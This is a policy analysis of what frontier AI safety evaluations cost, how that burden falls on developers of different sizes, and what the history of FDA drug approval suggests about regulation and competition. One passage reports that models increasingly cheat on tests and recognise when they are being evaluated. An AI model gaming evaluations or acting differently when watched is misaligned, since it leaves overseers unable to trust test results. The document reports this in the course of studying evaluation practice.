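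AISI did not publish dollar costs for its suite of 78 cyber tasks, but they are easy to estimate. The table below uses list prices from September 2025 and assumes that every run reaches its limit and that 90% of the tokens are input. At that ratio, the average price per million tokens is $21 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
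|---|---|---|
| Tokens for one attempt at all 78 tasks | 195 million | 3.9 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.1, one attempt | $4,100 | $82,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, five attempts | $20,500 | $410,000 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, five attempts | $130 | $2,500 |

One attempt at the higher limit could use more tokens than the entire HAL project. Newer models have replaced both of these models, so the dollar figures indicate only the scale. They are also closer to a maximum than an average, because a run stops when the agent succeeds and providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for input they have stored from an earlier step. If that discount applied to all the input, the $82,000 bill would fall to about $35,000. A developer testing its own model pays for hardware and electricity instead of the list price, so an outside evaluator without free access may pay considerably more for the same test.

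Spending more on tokens does not always raise scores enough to justify the money. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from AISI, compared seven benchmarks, with five attempts at each task. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to the average score. On a software benchmark that evaluators already run with generous limits, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. Scores on a medical benchmark barely changed.

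Offensive cyber tasks were among those that benefited most from larger token budgets. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on them were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even the $410,000 version of the test would not have measured their limits. Defensive security may be different. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents investigating attacks often spent the extra money on searches after they had missed the important clue, and that more expensive runs did not necessarily score higher.

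AISI is now looking for the point at which a larger budget stops helping a model complete harder tasks, and for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. If either works, it would save more on cyber tests than Ndzomga's shortened task lists.

### People, laboratories and software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues estimate that before they built shared software for the job, setting up one agent benchmark could take a person a week.

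Many tests also need human results for comparison. The evaluator METR hires software, machine learning and cybersecurity professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to attempt its tasks. One METR benchmark of AI research skills used 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each. At an assumed $150 an hour, the maximum of 568 hours would cost about $85,000. Evaluators can reuse these results for many models, but only until models become too capable for the tasks to measure. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

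Red-teaming experts have no comparable results to reuse, because they attack the safeguards of one particular model. Few prices for this work are public, but at the same assumed rate, ten specialists working for two weeks would cost $120,000 per round of testing.

The most expensive single evaluation with a public price tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. METR (2026) puts the cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 people with little laboratory experience work on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models with their safety filters off. Participants received hourly pay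 for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a secure laboratory.

Only 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial had just a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did get further through most of the steps, and the results probably rule out an average improvement of more than 2.6 times on a typical task. But the $1.9 million trial did not answer its main question, and a larger one would have cost more.

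METR considers the trial's cost less of an obstacle than people assume. It compares the trial with two written biology benchmarks, which cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and points out that most of the trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model adds little to the total. This applies when participants can switch between models, as they could in this trial. To learn how much each developer's model helps, researchers would need a separate group of participants for each model.

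A computer-based study doesn't need a laboratory, which presumably makes it much cheaper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave written questions and programming tasks to 10 novices without a science background and 47 with one. This kind of study can't show whether somebody would manage the physical work, where most of Active Site's participants failed.

Cybersecurity tests can be expensive to build. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a test in which models exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy the flaws on a market where governments also bid, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $500,000 to $1 million for ten. The estimate comes from a firm that sells evaluations, and one AI company told Canal that its model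 could find new flaws by itself.

### Time before release

More money can't always make an evaluation faster, as METR's account of its own work shows. A time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The runs should take a day, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because staff must set up secure access to an unreleased model, learn how it behaves, and restart runs when the equipment or the tasks break. Several people also check suspicious results for cheating.

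Developers do not always allow that long. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days with a model before its release, instead of the weeks they once had. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Running the 78 cyber tasks once at 50 million tokens each within five days would require up to 9,000 tokens a second continuously. A tester with a slower connection has to use lower token limits or skip tasks, and both make the model look less capable than it is.

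These conditions are hard for testers to challenge, even with a larger budget, because companies provide access voluntarily. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side".

Waiting for test results can delay a developer's income. If a new model would bring in an extra $100 million a year, each week of waiting postpones about $1.9 million in sales, as much as the Active Site trial cost. This loss occurs only if testing holds up the release, and a company can often test while it finishes other work. Some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training, partly because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before release. Starting earlier would shorten the final wait but add rounds of testing.

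### What evaluators and developers report spending

Academic and non-profit evaluators have published most of the figures above. Frontier developers disclose which tests they run, but no total cost for their safety testing appears to be public. This is a serious gap because developers do most of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and found that 68 percent were internal.

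*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. The prices in this section add up to a similar amount. The cyber suite at its higher limit, one set of human comparisons and one round of red teaming would together cost about $615,000, or about $2.5 million if the developer also paid for its own uplift trial. The actual bill could be far lower, since a developer would not pay list prices for its own model and could share the trial with other companies. It could also be higher, because this total leaves out permanent staff and covers only one round of tests.

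How heavy such a bill is depends on what else the company spends, which the next section takes up.

### What brings the cost down

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined token prices with benchmark results from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer.

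If the leading model costs $10,000 to test this year, then at those rates a model of the same ability would cost $1,000 to $2,000 to test next year, while the new leader would cost $30,000 to $180,000. A company catching up with last year's frontier could take the same test for far less than the leader paid. It would lose that advantage if a rule made every company match the leader's latest testing programme. The trend is less certain for coding agents than for question sets, because Gundlach and colleagues had so few prices for their software benchmark that their data are consistent with no decline.

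Reusing results would save money without any technical progress. Hugging Face points out that a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model, because published scores usually leave out the prompts, the scaffold and the individual answers. A shared format for complete results would let later groups build on the first group's work. Hugging Face says that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. This seems too optimistic for agent benchmarks, where using a result twice halves the cost at best and Ndzomga's method can already cut it slightly more. Reuse also doesn't make the first tests of a new model cheaper, and the most sensitive safety results may be too dangerous to share in full.

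Automation could reduce staff costs. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that AI agents will be able to run evaluations, attack other models' safeguards, write the required reports and correspond with regulators. It proposes that some rules take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply, partly so that the rules don't favour large firms. The paper gives no measured savings, and it expects automation not to remove work that needs a human participant or a physical presence, or any waiting period fixed by law. Uplift trials, for example, would still need novice participants.

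Some of this automation is already in use. Kapoor and colleagues had AI models read the records of their agents' runs and found that one scaffold had leaked answers to the agents, which invalidated results they had already paid for. METR uses AI models to flag possible cheating, but people still review the flagged runs. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them, so reviewers may have more flagged runs to check in future.

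## How heavy the cost is for developers of different sizes

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, it needs about 20 minutes to take in enough to pay for a $2.5 million testing programme, while a start-up with $20 million in yearly sales needs more than six weeks.

Analysts usually compare compliance cost with what a developer spends to build a model, since many developers have few or no sales. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 17 percent, mostly because they counted different things.

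### An estimate from 2023

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft Article 28b, the most demanding of the rules for general-purpose models that EU negotiators were then considering. The Future Society, a non-profit, wanted stricter rules. The final Act replaced Article 28b, so the totals no longer apply, but they clearly show how the burden changes with a developer's size.

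The Future Society assumed that the developer of a model trained with 10^24 operations would add five evaluation staff for three months. Three would be operations or legal officers on €200,000 a year, and two would be red-teaming researchers on €424,906, the highest salary it found in an Anthropic job advertisement. It assumed that the work would take a third longer with each tenfold increase in training compute.

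Outside experts would charge $3,000 a day and work ten days a month, for one month on most models and three on a 10^26 model, with help from the equivalent of one and a half of the developer's employees and €30,000 of support. The Future Society put the chance of failing and paying for a second evaluation at 10 percent for the smallest models and 90 percent for the largest. Documentation and a quality management system (a company's written procedures for controlling its own work) added a flat €360,000.

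| | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 | 1.8 times |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 | 4.1 times |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | None |
| Total compliance cost | €823,662 | €1,414,243 | 1.7 times |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1,993 million | 33 times |
| Compliance cost as a share of the combined total | 1.34% | 0.07% | |

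The cost of compliance rises by a factor of 1.7 while investment rises by a factor of 33, so the share of investment spent on compliance falls by a factor of about 19. Between these two points, a developer that invests ten times as much pays only about 43 percent more for compliance. The share is small for both developers, but much larger for the smaller one.

Investment rises 33-fold rather than 100-fold because The Future Society assumed that every developer has the same €41.4 million payroll and that only hardware and energy costs grow with compute. That payroll makes up 68 percent of the investment in the smaller model. For a company with half the payroll, the cost of safety evaluation would be 2 percent of the investment.

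The estimate also leaves out the cost of building a red-teaming operation, which an entrant would need before it could add the five extra staff. The Future Society assumed that every affected company already had such an operation, which was reasonable for OpenAI or Google in 2023.

### Two American estimates

*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) estimated that a high-quality set of evaluations costs about $235,000, which was 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3 percent of the $78 million for GPT-4. Wilson, an analyst at the Center for AI Policy who favoured mandatory testing, concluded that the cost of training, rather than of testing, was concentrating the market.

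Her article doesn't break down the $235,000. It lists uplift studies among the possible tests, yet the total is only an eighth of what Active Site's laboratory trial cost. She allowed for a large error, and her argument holds even if the tests cost ten times as much, since they would still cost only about 1.2 percent as much as Gemini's training. Poleg writes in *The price of the frontier* that frontier training has also become roughly ten times more expensive since GPT-4.

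Wilson and The Future Society used very different figures for the cost of GPT-4. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips and valued the investment at €457 million, which made compliance 0.22 percent of it. Wilson used $78 million, and the same compliance bill would be 1.4 percent of that.

Critics of regulation suspect that official cost estimates are too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, tested this for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He took official estimates for two California privacy rules and for a proposed federal rule requiring quarterly reports from developers of the largest models. He then asked three AI models to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours compliance would take.

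| First-year hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California rules on automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reports on large models | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concluded that officials systematically underestimate the burden, though he called all the estimates "heroic". The table is weak evidence for his conclusion, because ChatGPT's first-year figures are close to or below the official ones, and chatbots have no experience of complying with rules.

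A simpler weakness of the official federal figure is that it comes from dividing 5,000 hours among 15 companies, the most that officials expected the rule to cover. With five companies, each would need 1,000 hours, which is close to Claude's answer. But even 1,140 hours would cost only about $169,000 at the $148 an hour that Rinehart quotes for consultants. The rule also covered reports, which cost far less than tests.

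### Where the 17 percent figure comes from

The estimate that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system comes from a study for the European Commission, though a commentary in Fortune attributes it to "industry estimates." *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated the cost of five proposed requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as record-keeping and human oversight.

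Renda and colleagues estimated that compliance would cost €29,277 a year, or 17.2 percent of the €170,000 they assumed it costs to develop an average AI system. The total covers 343 hours of work at €32 an hour, €12,800 for a fifth of a full-time employee, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for data. Accuracy and robustness, the requirement closest to safety evaluation, accounted for €10,733, or 6.3 percent of the development cost. They expected the total to fall to 11 percent by 2025 as companies learned the rules and got credit for work they already did.

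The wider claim spread through a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also warned that a small or mid-sized firm could pay up to €400,000. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, which it took to be about a tenth of the market, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

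CEPS guessed that Mueller had applied 17 percent to all European AI investment, and the arithmetic supports this. Renda and colleagues' higher forecast for 2021 to 2025 totals €182 billion, and 17 percent of that is €31 billion. Applying their allowances for existing practice and limited coverage reduces the figure to about €2.4 billion.

The €400,000 figure is harder to dismiss. It combines the study's upper estimate of €330,000 to set up a quality management system with €71,400 for a year's upkeep. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports Commission staff's objection that most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. According to Tech Monitor, they called a company that had to start from nothing a "truly exceptional case". Such companies may be rare among medical device makers, but a software start-up entering such a market could easily be one.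 Renda and colleagues themselves wrote that this one-off expense might deter new entrants while having less effect on companies that had already paid it.

Later papers repeat the 17 percent figure without its conditions and use it to mean different things. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) applies it to the development costs of affected AI projects. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) attributes it to compliance assessments costing €7,500 each, which would be 17 percent only of a project worth about €44,000. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) puts the cost of the AI Act as a whole at "up to 17%" of an AI system's total expense.

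Renda and colleagues' estimate that compliance costs about 17% of investment cannot show whether rules favour large developers, because they assumed that cost rises in proportion to investment. In their method, a €340,000 system counts as two €170,000 units, so it costs twice as much as one unit to bring into compliance. Applying the same percentage to The Future Society's figure of €457 million for GPT-4 gives a compliance cost of €79 million, about 76 times what The Future Society calculated from actual tasks.

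### Three developers in 2026

The estimate here updates The Future Society's with the prices in the previous section. It assumes that each developer runs every test for each release, pays list prices, and neither reuses nor shares results. The costs of staff, outside evaluation and paperwork are The Future Society's figures for 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 operations, converted at its rate of $1.08 to the euro and not adjusted for wage growth. Some of the work overlaps, so the totals are probably too high.

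The leading laboratory releases six models a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some of that pays for serving customers, so the calculation assumes that half, $20 billion, goes to research and training.

The newcomer releases one model and spends $300 million on it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier training programme this year. The small firm spends $1 million, mostly on salaries, to adapt an open-weight model that is as cheap to run as Gemini 2.0 Flash was. The $1 million is a round number chosen for illustration.

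| | Leading laboratory | Well-funded newcomer | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a year | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyber tests, per release | $410,000 | $410,000 | $2,500 |
| Human comparisons, per release | $85,000 | $85,000 | $85,000 |
| Expert red teaming, per release | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Novice uplift trial, per release | $1.9 million | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| Extra internal staff, per release | $696,000 | $522,000 | $392,000 |
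| Outside evaluation, per release | $443,000 | $149,000 | $109,000 |
| Paperwork, per year | $389,000 | $389,000 | $389,000 |
| Total per year | $22.3 million | $3.6 million | $3.0 million |
| Yearly development spending | $20 billion | $300 million | $1 million |
| Share of development spending | 0.11% | 1.2% | 300% |

The newcomer's share is about eleven times the leader's, but still too small to keep out a company that can raise $300 million. In the free-entry model described earlier, a 1.2 percent increase in every firm's fixed costs reduces the number of firms by well under 1 percent. Without the uplift trials, the shares fall to about 0.05 percent for the leader and 0.6 percent for the newcomer.

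The small firm could not survive the full programme, which would quadruple its fixed costs. In the same model, an increase that large cuts the number of firms by at least half. Even without the uplift trial, the tests would cost more than the product. No frontier law requires such a firm to run the full programme, and it could afford a modest check. The cheap cyber run, two specialists for a week and about $32,000 of documentation would cost roughly $47,000, or 4.7 percent of its budget.

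The EU's high-risk rules are a more realistic threat to a small firm that sells, for example, a recruitment or credit-scoring tool. At 2021 prices, setting up a quality management system would cost 21 to 36 percent of the firm's $1 million, and maintaining it would cost about another 8 percent a year. The firm could spread most of that expense across a second product.

The leader's share is shrinking quickly. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Nolan's earlier article, *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (2026). The same $22.3 million would have been 0.6 percent of half that amount.

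The burden of safety evaluation on a newcomer depends heavily on how much it must spend to catch up. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a developer can now spend single-digit millions of dollars to replicate a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. The $3.6 million evaluation bill would be 72 percent of the cost of a $5 million training run.

The final training run is only part of a model's cost, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of it going to the final runs of released models. Similarly, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) objects that the Chinese company DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million for its V3 model omitted the cost of a stronger model that helped to train it. If the newcomer's $5 million run is also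 a tenth of its development cost, testing adds about 7 percent. An imitator can skip some of the research, so testing would probably add a higher percentage to its costs. But cheaper training methods might also bring its model below 10^25 operations, where the European duties normally don't apply.

### Costs that the shares leave out

Waiting for an evaluation to finish may cost a newcomer more than the testing itself. The Future Society counted the months of evaluation only as staff time. A company that spends $300 million a year spends $25 million in a month, seven times its testing bill in the table. If a month-long evaluation delays its only product, the company may have to raise that $25 million from investors, whereas a leading laboratory can keep selling its existing models.

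Legal uncertainty adds to compliance costs, but the main European estimate, by Renda and colleagues, excludes fees for external lawyers and consultants because they vary so much between companies. It does note that these fees are a greater burden for small firms. The European Commission has since warned that late technical standards and delays in naming authorities and assessment bodies could significantly raise compliance costs. The Fortune commentary gives an extreme American example: PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up, budgeted $10,000 for compliance and paid more than $344,000 per deployment before it closed. The commentary, which argues for a single federal law, does not show that compliance caused the closure.

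It also cites a finding that tripling a start-up's fixed compliance costs turns a 13 percent profit margin into a 7 percent loss. For that to be true, compliance must already take 10 percent of the start-up's revenue. The example fits a small firm with heavy compliance duties much better than a frontier developer.

Small firms also pay more per hour for the same work because they rarely need a full-time specialist and hire consultants instead. Rinehart calculated that California's 120-hour risk assessment costs $6,768 at official wages and $17,760 at consultants' rates. For frontier testing, qualified evaluators may be unavailable at any price. The Future Society acknowledged that academics and non-profits were doing most outside evaluations, so existing fees did not show what commercial evaluators would charge.

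Frequent updates raise testing costs. If the newcomer released four versions a year and had to repeat every test for each one, its cost would rise from 1.2 to 4.4 percent of its spending. Falling prices may not offset this increase, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a leading software benchmark had stayed roughly constant. A rule that required full tests only after a large gain in capability would spare the newcomer much of this expense.

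The Future Society budgeted only for a repeat evaluation when a model fails, and it assumed every model would pass the repeat. But a developer might have to retrain the model or abandon it. If the newcomer had a 5 percent chance of losing its $300 million investment, the expected loss would be $15 million, about four times its testing bill. The leading laboratory could abandon one of its six releases and still sell the other five. The risk would be greatest under premarket approval, which none of the four frontier laws requires. The cost of failure is also the hardest to remove without weakening the rule, because a test protects the public only if a dangerous model can fail it.

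## Drug approval: how testing costs affected small and large firms

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. Economists have argued for more than fifty years about how this requirement affects competition. They have better evidence than anyone yet has for AI, because Congress made the tests much more demanding in 1962 and Britain did not follow until 1971, which allows comparisons over time and between the two countries.

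### The 1962 rule and the three phases of testing

A 1938 law required drug companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but a company could start selling the drug after sixty days if the agency did nothing. The Kefauver–Harris Amendments of 1962 ended this automatic approval, required scientific evidence that the drug was effective, and gave the FDA power over the research itself. Before testing a drug in people, a company now had to submit its animal results and a plan for the human trials.

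Senator Estes Kefauver wanted to lower drug prices. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, his bill lacked support until the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects. Congress then passed a revised bill that required rigorous and expensive trials but left out most of the measures meant to increase price competition.

The new standard also applied to drugs already on the market, so incumbents had no permanent exemption for their existing products. According to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, the FDA enlisted 30 panels of specialists to check the drugs it had cleared since 1938, and they had assessed more than 3,400 by the early 1980s.

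*Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed*, by Wouters, McKee and Luyten, describes the three phases that human testing normally has. Phase 1 tests for side effects and a tolerable dose, usually in up to 100 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 provides the first evidence that the drug helps patients, and enrolls up to a few hundred of them. Phase 3 can involve several thousand patients and last four years, and is meant to confirm that the chosen dose does more good than harm. The averages below come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, by Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024).

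| | Participants per trial | Spending per drug | Drugs that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 51 | $7.1 million | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 235 | $21.0 million | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 630 | $89.3 million | 66% |

The FDA approves 88 percent of the drugs submitted to it after phase 3. Multiplying that rate by the success rates for the three trial phases gives a drug entering phase 1 a one in eight chance of approval. Successful drugs take about seven years to go from phase 1 to approval.

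### What a new drug costs

*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of developing 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. Median direct spending was $150 million, and the mean was $369 million. Including failures and the cost of capital, the median was $708 million and the mean was $1.31 billion. A few very expensive drugs raise the mean, and leaving out two of the 38 lowers it by about a quarter.

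The adjustment for failures adds the cost of failed drugs to the cost of each approved one. If one drug in eight is approved and phase 1 costs $7.1 million per drug, a company spends about $57 million on phase 1 trials for every drug it brings to market. The cost of capital is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. At the 8.1 percent a year that Mulcahy and colleagues used, $10 million spent eight years before approval counts as $18.6 million. At Sertkaya and colleagues' 11 percent, it counts as $23 million.

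| | Data | Median full cost | Mean full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulcahy and colleagues | Research spending of 268 listed companies, applied to 38 drugs | $708 million | $1.31 billion |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Contracts for clinical trials, 2000–2018 | Not reported | $879 million |
| Wouters and colleagues | Company filings on 63 drugs approved in 2009–2018 | $1.14 billion | $1.56 billion |

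The 63 drugs in the last row are fewer than a fifth of those the FDA approved in that decade, and they come mainly from smaller firms, because large ones seldom publish spending on individual drugs. The median cost is also sensitive to the assumed failure rate. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2022) reported mistakes in their data in *Errors in source data for study of drug development costs*. The corrected paper lowers the chance of approval for a drug entering phase 2 from 35 percent to 21 percent and raises the median cost from $985 million to $1.14 billion. An older, much-quoted estimate of $2.8 billion relies on confidential drug company figures that outsiders can't check.

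These totals combine the costs of testing and discovery. Sertkaya and colleagues put direct spending at $173 million per approved drug. Human trials account for 68 percent of that, studies after approval for 24 percent, work before human trials for 7 percent, and the FDA application and review for 1.5 percent. After the adjustments, the share for work before human trials rises to 40 percent, because most early candidates fail and the money spent on them is tied up longest. The share for human trials falls to 53 percent, or about $466 million. The 40 percent is the weakest of these figures. It covers laboratory and animal safety tests as well as discovery, and Sertkaya and colleagues had to derive it from a ratio in an earlier study.

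A single required trial costs far less than these totals. *From Signal to Certainty*, a 2026 article on trials of lung-disease drugs, puts the median cost of a pivotal trial, the kind the FDA relies on for its decision, at about $19 million. The figure ranges from $5.9 million for trials with up to 100 patients to $77.2 million for those with more than 1,000. Two trials at the median price would cost $38 million, a quarter of Mulcahy and colleagues' median direct spending and 5 percent of their median full cost. But the article warns that requiring two trials could nearly double the cost of development. That estimate seems too high for a typical drug, though a second trial may also delay sales.

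Even the $466 million includes more than compliance costs. A careful company would run some trials without being required to, and many companies run extra ones to support their marketing or win approval for another disease. To estimate what the law added, economists have compared the industry before and after 1962.

### Did the rule cause the fall in new drugs?

Companies introduced 233 new drugs in the United States from 1957 to 1961, 93 from 1962 to 1966 and 76 from 1967 to 1971, according to *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, a 1978 study by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas. These figures count only new chemical compounds, not new brands or combinations of existing drugs.

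In a well-known 1973 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the amendments for the whole decline in new drugs. He assumed that companies develop more drugs when demand grows, and he measured demand by such things as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted this relationship to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict how many drugs would have appeared afterwards under the old law. He estimated the amendments' effect as the gap between this prediction and the actual number.

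Grabowski and colleagues objected that this method attributes the effects of everything else that changed after 1962 to the rule. Companies may already have made the easier discoveries during the 1950s. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and manufacturers, who might have become more cautious even if, as the economist Stanley Lebergott put it, the entire FDA staff "had gone fishing". Toxicology had also improved, and companies might have adopted its more expensive tests to protect themselves from lawsuits.

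The FDA instead argued that the missing drugs were no loss. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman had used judgments from hospitals, state welfare agencies' expert panels and the American Medical Association to estimate how many new drugs were ineffective. By these standards, fewer than 10 percent were ineffective either before or after 1962, so a ban on ineffective drugs could not explain a two-thirds fall in the number of new drugs.

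Sales figures also count against the FDA's argument. New drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 took 20 percent of the market, or about 0.09 percent each, while those introduced from 1967 to 1971 took 5.5 percent, or about 0.07 percent each. If the rule had mostly removed poor products, the remaining ones should have sold better on average.

But doctors' purchases and opinions are an imperfect measure of whether a drug works, because a useless drug can sell well for years. The rule existed because companies had been selling drugs without having to prove they worked. The evidence makes it unlikely that all the lost drugs were worthless, but it doesn't show how many patients they would have helped or how many the rule protected from bad drugs.

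### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to try to separate the rule's effect from other explanations. Scientific difficulties and the fear caused by thalidomide should have affected both countries. Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963, but it didn't require formal proof that they worked until 1971. The method is an early form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar, unaffected group.

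The study measured each country's research productivity as the number of new drugs its laboratories discovered and brought to market at home, divided by its research spending about five years earlier.

| New drugs per $1 million of research (1963 dollars) | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

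Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If the British decline reflects every cause except the American rule, the rule accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.1. Regressions on the yearly figures gave similar estimates, from 1.8 to 2.3. Grabowski and colleagues concluded that the amendments had at least doubled the cost of a new drug, but that other causes also accounted for much of the decline in productivity.

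They considered this a cautious estimate. Britain had tightened its own rules somewhat in 1963, and British companies that hoped to sell in America had to meet American standards. Both would have lowered British productivity and so made the American rule look less harmful than it was.

A more basic weakness is that the comparison includes only two years of British data from before 1962, too few to show that productivity in the two industries had been moving in parallel. American productivity was already falling by roughly 10 percent a year in the late 1950s. If it would have fallen faster than Britain's even without the law, the method would wrongly attribute the extra decline to the law.

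Later events make that less likely. After Britain began to require proof of effectiveness in 1971, its productivity fell by more than half, while America's fell by about a quarter. As in the first comparison, the country that had just tightened its rules did worse, though this comparison is less reliable because American companies were moving research to Britain in those years.

### Small firms lost more

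*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) again used Britain as the comparison, but estimated separate effects for American firms with large and small research budgets rather than one average. Small firms suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest firms had only moderate declines in productivity, and their sales rose by more than enough to offset these declines because they faced less competition.

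This is the strongest evidence in the drug industry for the entrenchment claim. It also fits the drop in new drugs' share of the market from 20 to 5.5 percent, since established products faced fewer new competitors. In the terms of the economic models described earlier, the rule raised costs for every firm, but more for the rivals of established firms.

The British comparison has to rule out more here than in the 1978 study. It can account for a worldwide decline in research productivity, but drug research may also have been shifting towards large laboratories for scientific reasons, which an overall British trend would not reveal. A gain for large firms also does not show that they obtained the rule for that purpose, and the history of Kefauver's bill suggests that public alarm mattered more.

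### Why large firms get faster approval

Large companies also seem to have an advantage once their drugs reach the regulator. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) examined 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months, the agency had approved more than 40 percent of the drugs from companies with the highest sales, but 15 percent of those from small companies. About a quarter of the small companies' drugs never received approval.

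Carpenter and colleagues found little support for the assumption, common among earlier researchers, that large firms used political influence. Foreign firms, which have less influence in Washington, got approvals about two months sooner than American ones, and older firms waited longer than younger ones. Lobbying made no consistent difference once the analysis accounted for how many drugs a firm had submitted before.

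Companies with six more past submissions waited about three months less for approval. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the FDA hesitates longer over companies whose work it doesn't know because it cannot easily undo the damage to its reputation from approving a dangerous drug. The FDA's familiarity with large firms accounted for 30 to 55 percent of their advantage. Much of the rest came from large firms' skill at being among the first with a drug for a disease whose patients were well organised. Patients press the FDA hardest when they have no treatment, and the pressure eases after the first approvals.

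A three-month wait is expensive for a small company. Among the listed firms that Mulcahy and colleagues studied, those outside the top 20 spent an average of $140 million on research in 2019. A firm with that budget would spend about $35 million during the wait if it kept paying its staff and running its laboratories.

Carpenter and colleagues could observe only the drugs that companies submitted. The FDA also influences which drugs companies abandon during trials, and political favors at that stage would not appear in the data. Large firms' drugs may also have been better. Still, regulators can favor incumbents without being corrupt, just by being more cautious with companies they don't know.

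### Cheaper trials for large companies

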